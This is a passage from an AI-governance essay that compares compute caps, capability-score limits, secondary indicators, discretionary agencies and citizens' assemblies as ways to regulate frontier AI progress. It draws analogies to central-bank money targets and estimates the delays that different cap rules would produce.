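A limit on pretraining loss or a capability score is closer to the outcome than a limit on compute, just as a spending target is closer than a money target. But developers can change a score without changing what a model can do. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its measured perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

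Auditors would notice that trick at once. They would have more trouble if a company switched from predicting the next token to predicting several at a time, because the change might be a way around the limit or ordinary research. To find out which, they would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Statisticians never had to investigate banks this way to measure how much money people held.

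A third approach is to keep the compute limit but watch a second indicator for signs that the limit has stopped working, as the European Central Bank did with money. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, wants to know how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems. AI's share of development work could warn regulators of faster efficiency growth before it showed up in finished models.

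A second indicator can also be wrong, as total borrowing was in the 1980s. Regulators need to decide in advance what to do when two indicators disagree. If they always follow the more alarming one, they reduce the risk of missing a real acceleration, but they will sometimes slow AI unnecessarily.

In the worked example, the fixed allowance leaves effective compute 26% above the planned level after one year, at twice that level after two years and at four times after three. A yearly review would therefore catch the error while it was still small, provided the reviewers measured it from the original path rather than from the level effective compute had reached.

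A year may still be too long if progress speeds up sharply. Mehta would base safeguards on trends over a few weeks to a few quarters. Regulators could also tighten the safeguards immediately if a model scored above a preset level on a test of dangerous capabilities.

Each review also gives companies a chance to lobby, and the reviewers may fail to agree. The old compute limit would then stay in force. Rising efficiency loosens that limit every year, so companies that wanted a looser one would gain from the deadlock. Legislators could reverse that incentive by writing a declining allowance into the law and allowing an increase only if the reviewers vote for it.

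The remaining option is to leave the decision to a body with discretion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei has moved in this direction. In September he suggested either capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reached a capability threshold without adequate safety and security. By November he preferred the second, with a qualified agency in charge, because it rewards companies for making models safer. Such a threshold doesn't depend on how a developer reached a capability, so efficiency gains cannot loosen it. But the agency has to recognize the capability and judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

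Mehta proposes "guided discretion," which resembles Bernanke's constrained discretion. Regulators would publish an index of how fast capabilities were advancing and would have to respond to it publicly, but they could still decide how much to tighten the safeguards. The Bundesbank similarly had to explain why it missed its targets.

*The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a case in which judgment did better than a model. In the early 1990s official data had not caught up with a boom in productivity, and standard models suggested that the economy was close to its limits, but Greenspan judged that it was not. The essay uses the episode to argue that the Federal Reserve should not stifle investment in AI, and does not apply it to limits on AI itself. If Greenspan had been wrong, inflation would have risen and the Federal Reserve could have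 raised interest rates, but an official who took the same gamble with AI would have less protection against a mistake.

The AI Futures Project considers a discretionary system best in principle. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company was creating, and the government would enforce a maximum, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That is about 11% over a year, so the example is not strict. Unlike a compute limit, this system would let companies advance quickly when they had good evidence of safety. But the group accepts that because the estimates are subjective, the system would be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

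Officials with discretion would also face a temptation like the one Kydland and Prescott described. Each new model would offer immediate benefits, and the extra risk of approving it would usually look small. An agency that made the best decision in each case could end up allowing much faster progress than it had planned. Companies that expected this would have less reason to invest in safeguards.

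*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. This would protect the decision from some of the people with the most to gain from rapid progress. The members would still depend on experts for the same disputed measurements, and governments would have to enforce the assembly's decisions.

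### The case for a crude cap

Unlike every alternative, a fixed compute cap needs no better measurements or further judgment once regulators have chosen its level, and it would still delay AI progress. Suppose that without a limit, training compute would grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, close to the recent rate, and that efficiency grows as in the worked example regardless of the limit. The table shows how much each rule delays the level of effective compute that developers reach after four years.

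| Rule | Total growth in effective compute | When developers would have reached that level without a limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowance | 4.2 | After 3.2 years | 10 months |
| Adjusted allowance | 3.75 | After 2.9 years | 13 months |
| Target met exactly | 3.2 | After 2.5 years | 18 months |

The fixed allowance provides more than half the delay that perfect regulators could achieve, even though it misses the target by a factor of ten. The adjusted rule adds only three months. If estimating efficiency would take years of argument between regulators and developers, a crude cap that started a year earlier might well do more good. The delay would be longer if the cap also slowed research into efficiency, and shorter if developers responded by putting more effort into that research.

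A cap could also lead to better rules. Lifland argues that nearly all proposals for slowing AI, short of shutting down the chips, require companies to keep records of how they use their compute and let outside auditors verify those records. Regulators would need the same records to enforce a simple cap, such as one that permanently held AI research to 10% of a company's compute. Once the auditors were in place, the government could move to a more sophisticated rule.

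The monetary record partly supports this. Inflation fell in the United States while the Federal Reserve was using M1 targets that later proved unreliable, and Germany kept inflation low while missing nearly half of its targets. But neither central bank kept money growth fixed when circumstances changed, so their success is better evidence for adopting an imperfect target than for leaving it unchanged.

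A crude cap could also create false confidence, as the Federal Reserve's unadjusted figures could in 1981. The public might see every AI company obeying its compute limit and assume that progress was under control. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing an estimate of effective compute beside the compute figures, even if they did not trust the estimate enough to base a limit on it.

Unused computing power is harder to deal with. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* argued that a limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, in which computing power doubles about every two years. Otherwise, the available compute would increasingly exceed what developers may use, and anyone who broke the limit could rush ahead. The proposed limit meets this condition because it doubles every 18 months, but an allowance that shrinks to offset rising efficiency does not.

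Correcting for drift therefore increases the reward for breaking the limit, but the limit weakens if regulators don't correct for it. Restricting research as well as training runs would ease both problems, because there would be fewer efficiency gains to offset. Without limits on research, a fixed cap is most useful in its first year or two, when it has drifted least and developers have built up the fewest unused chips and methods.
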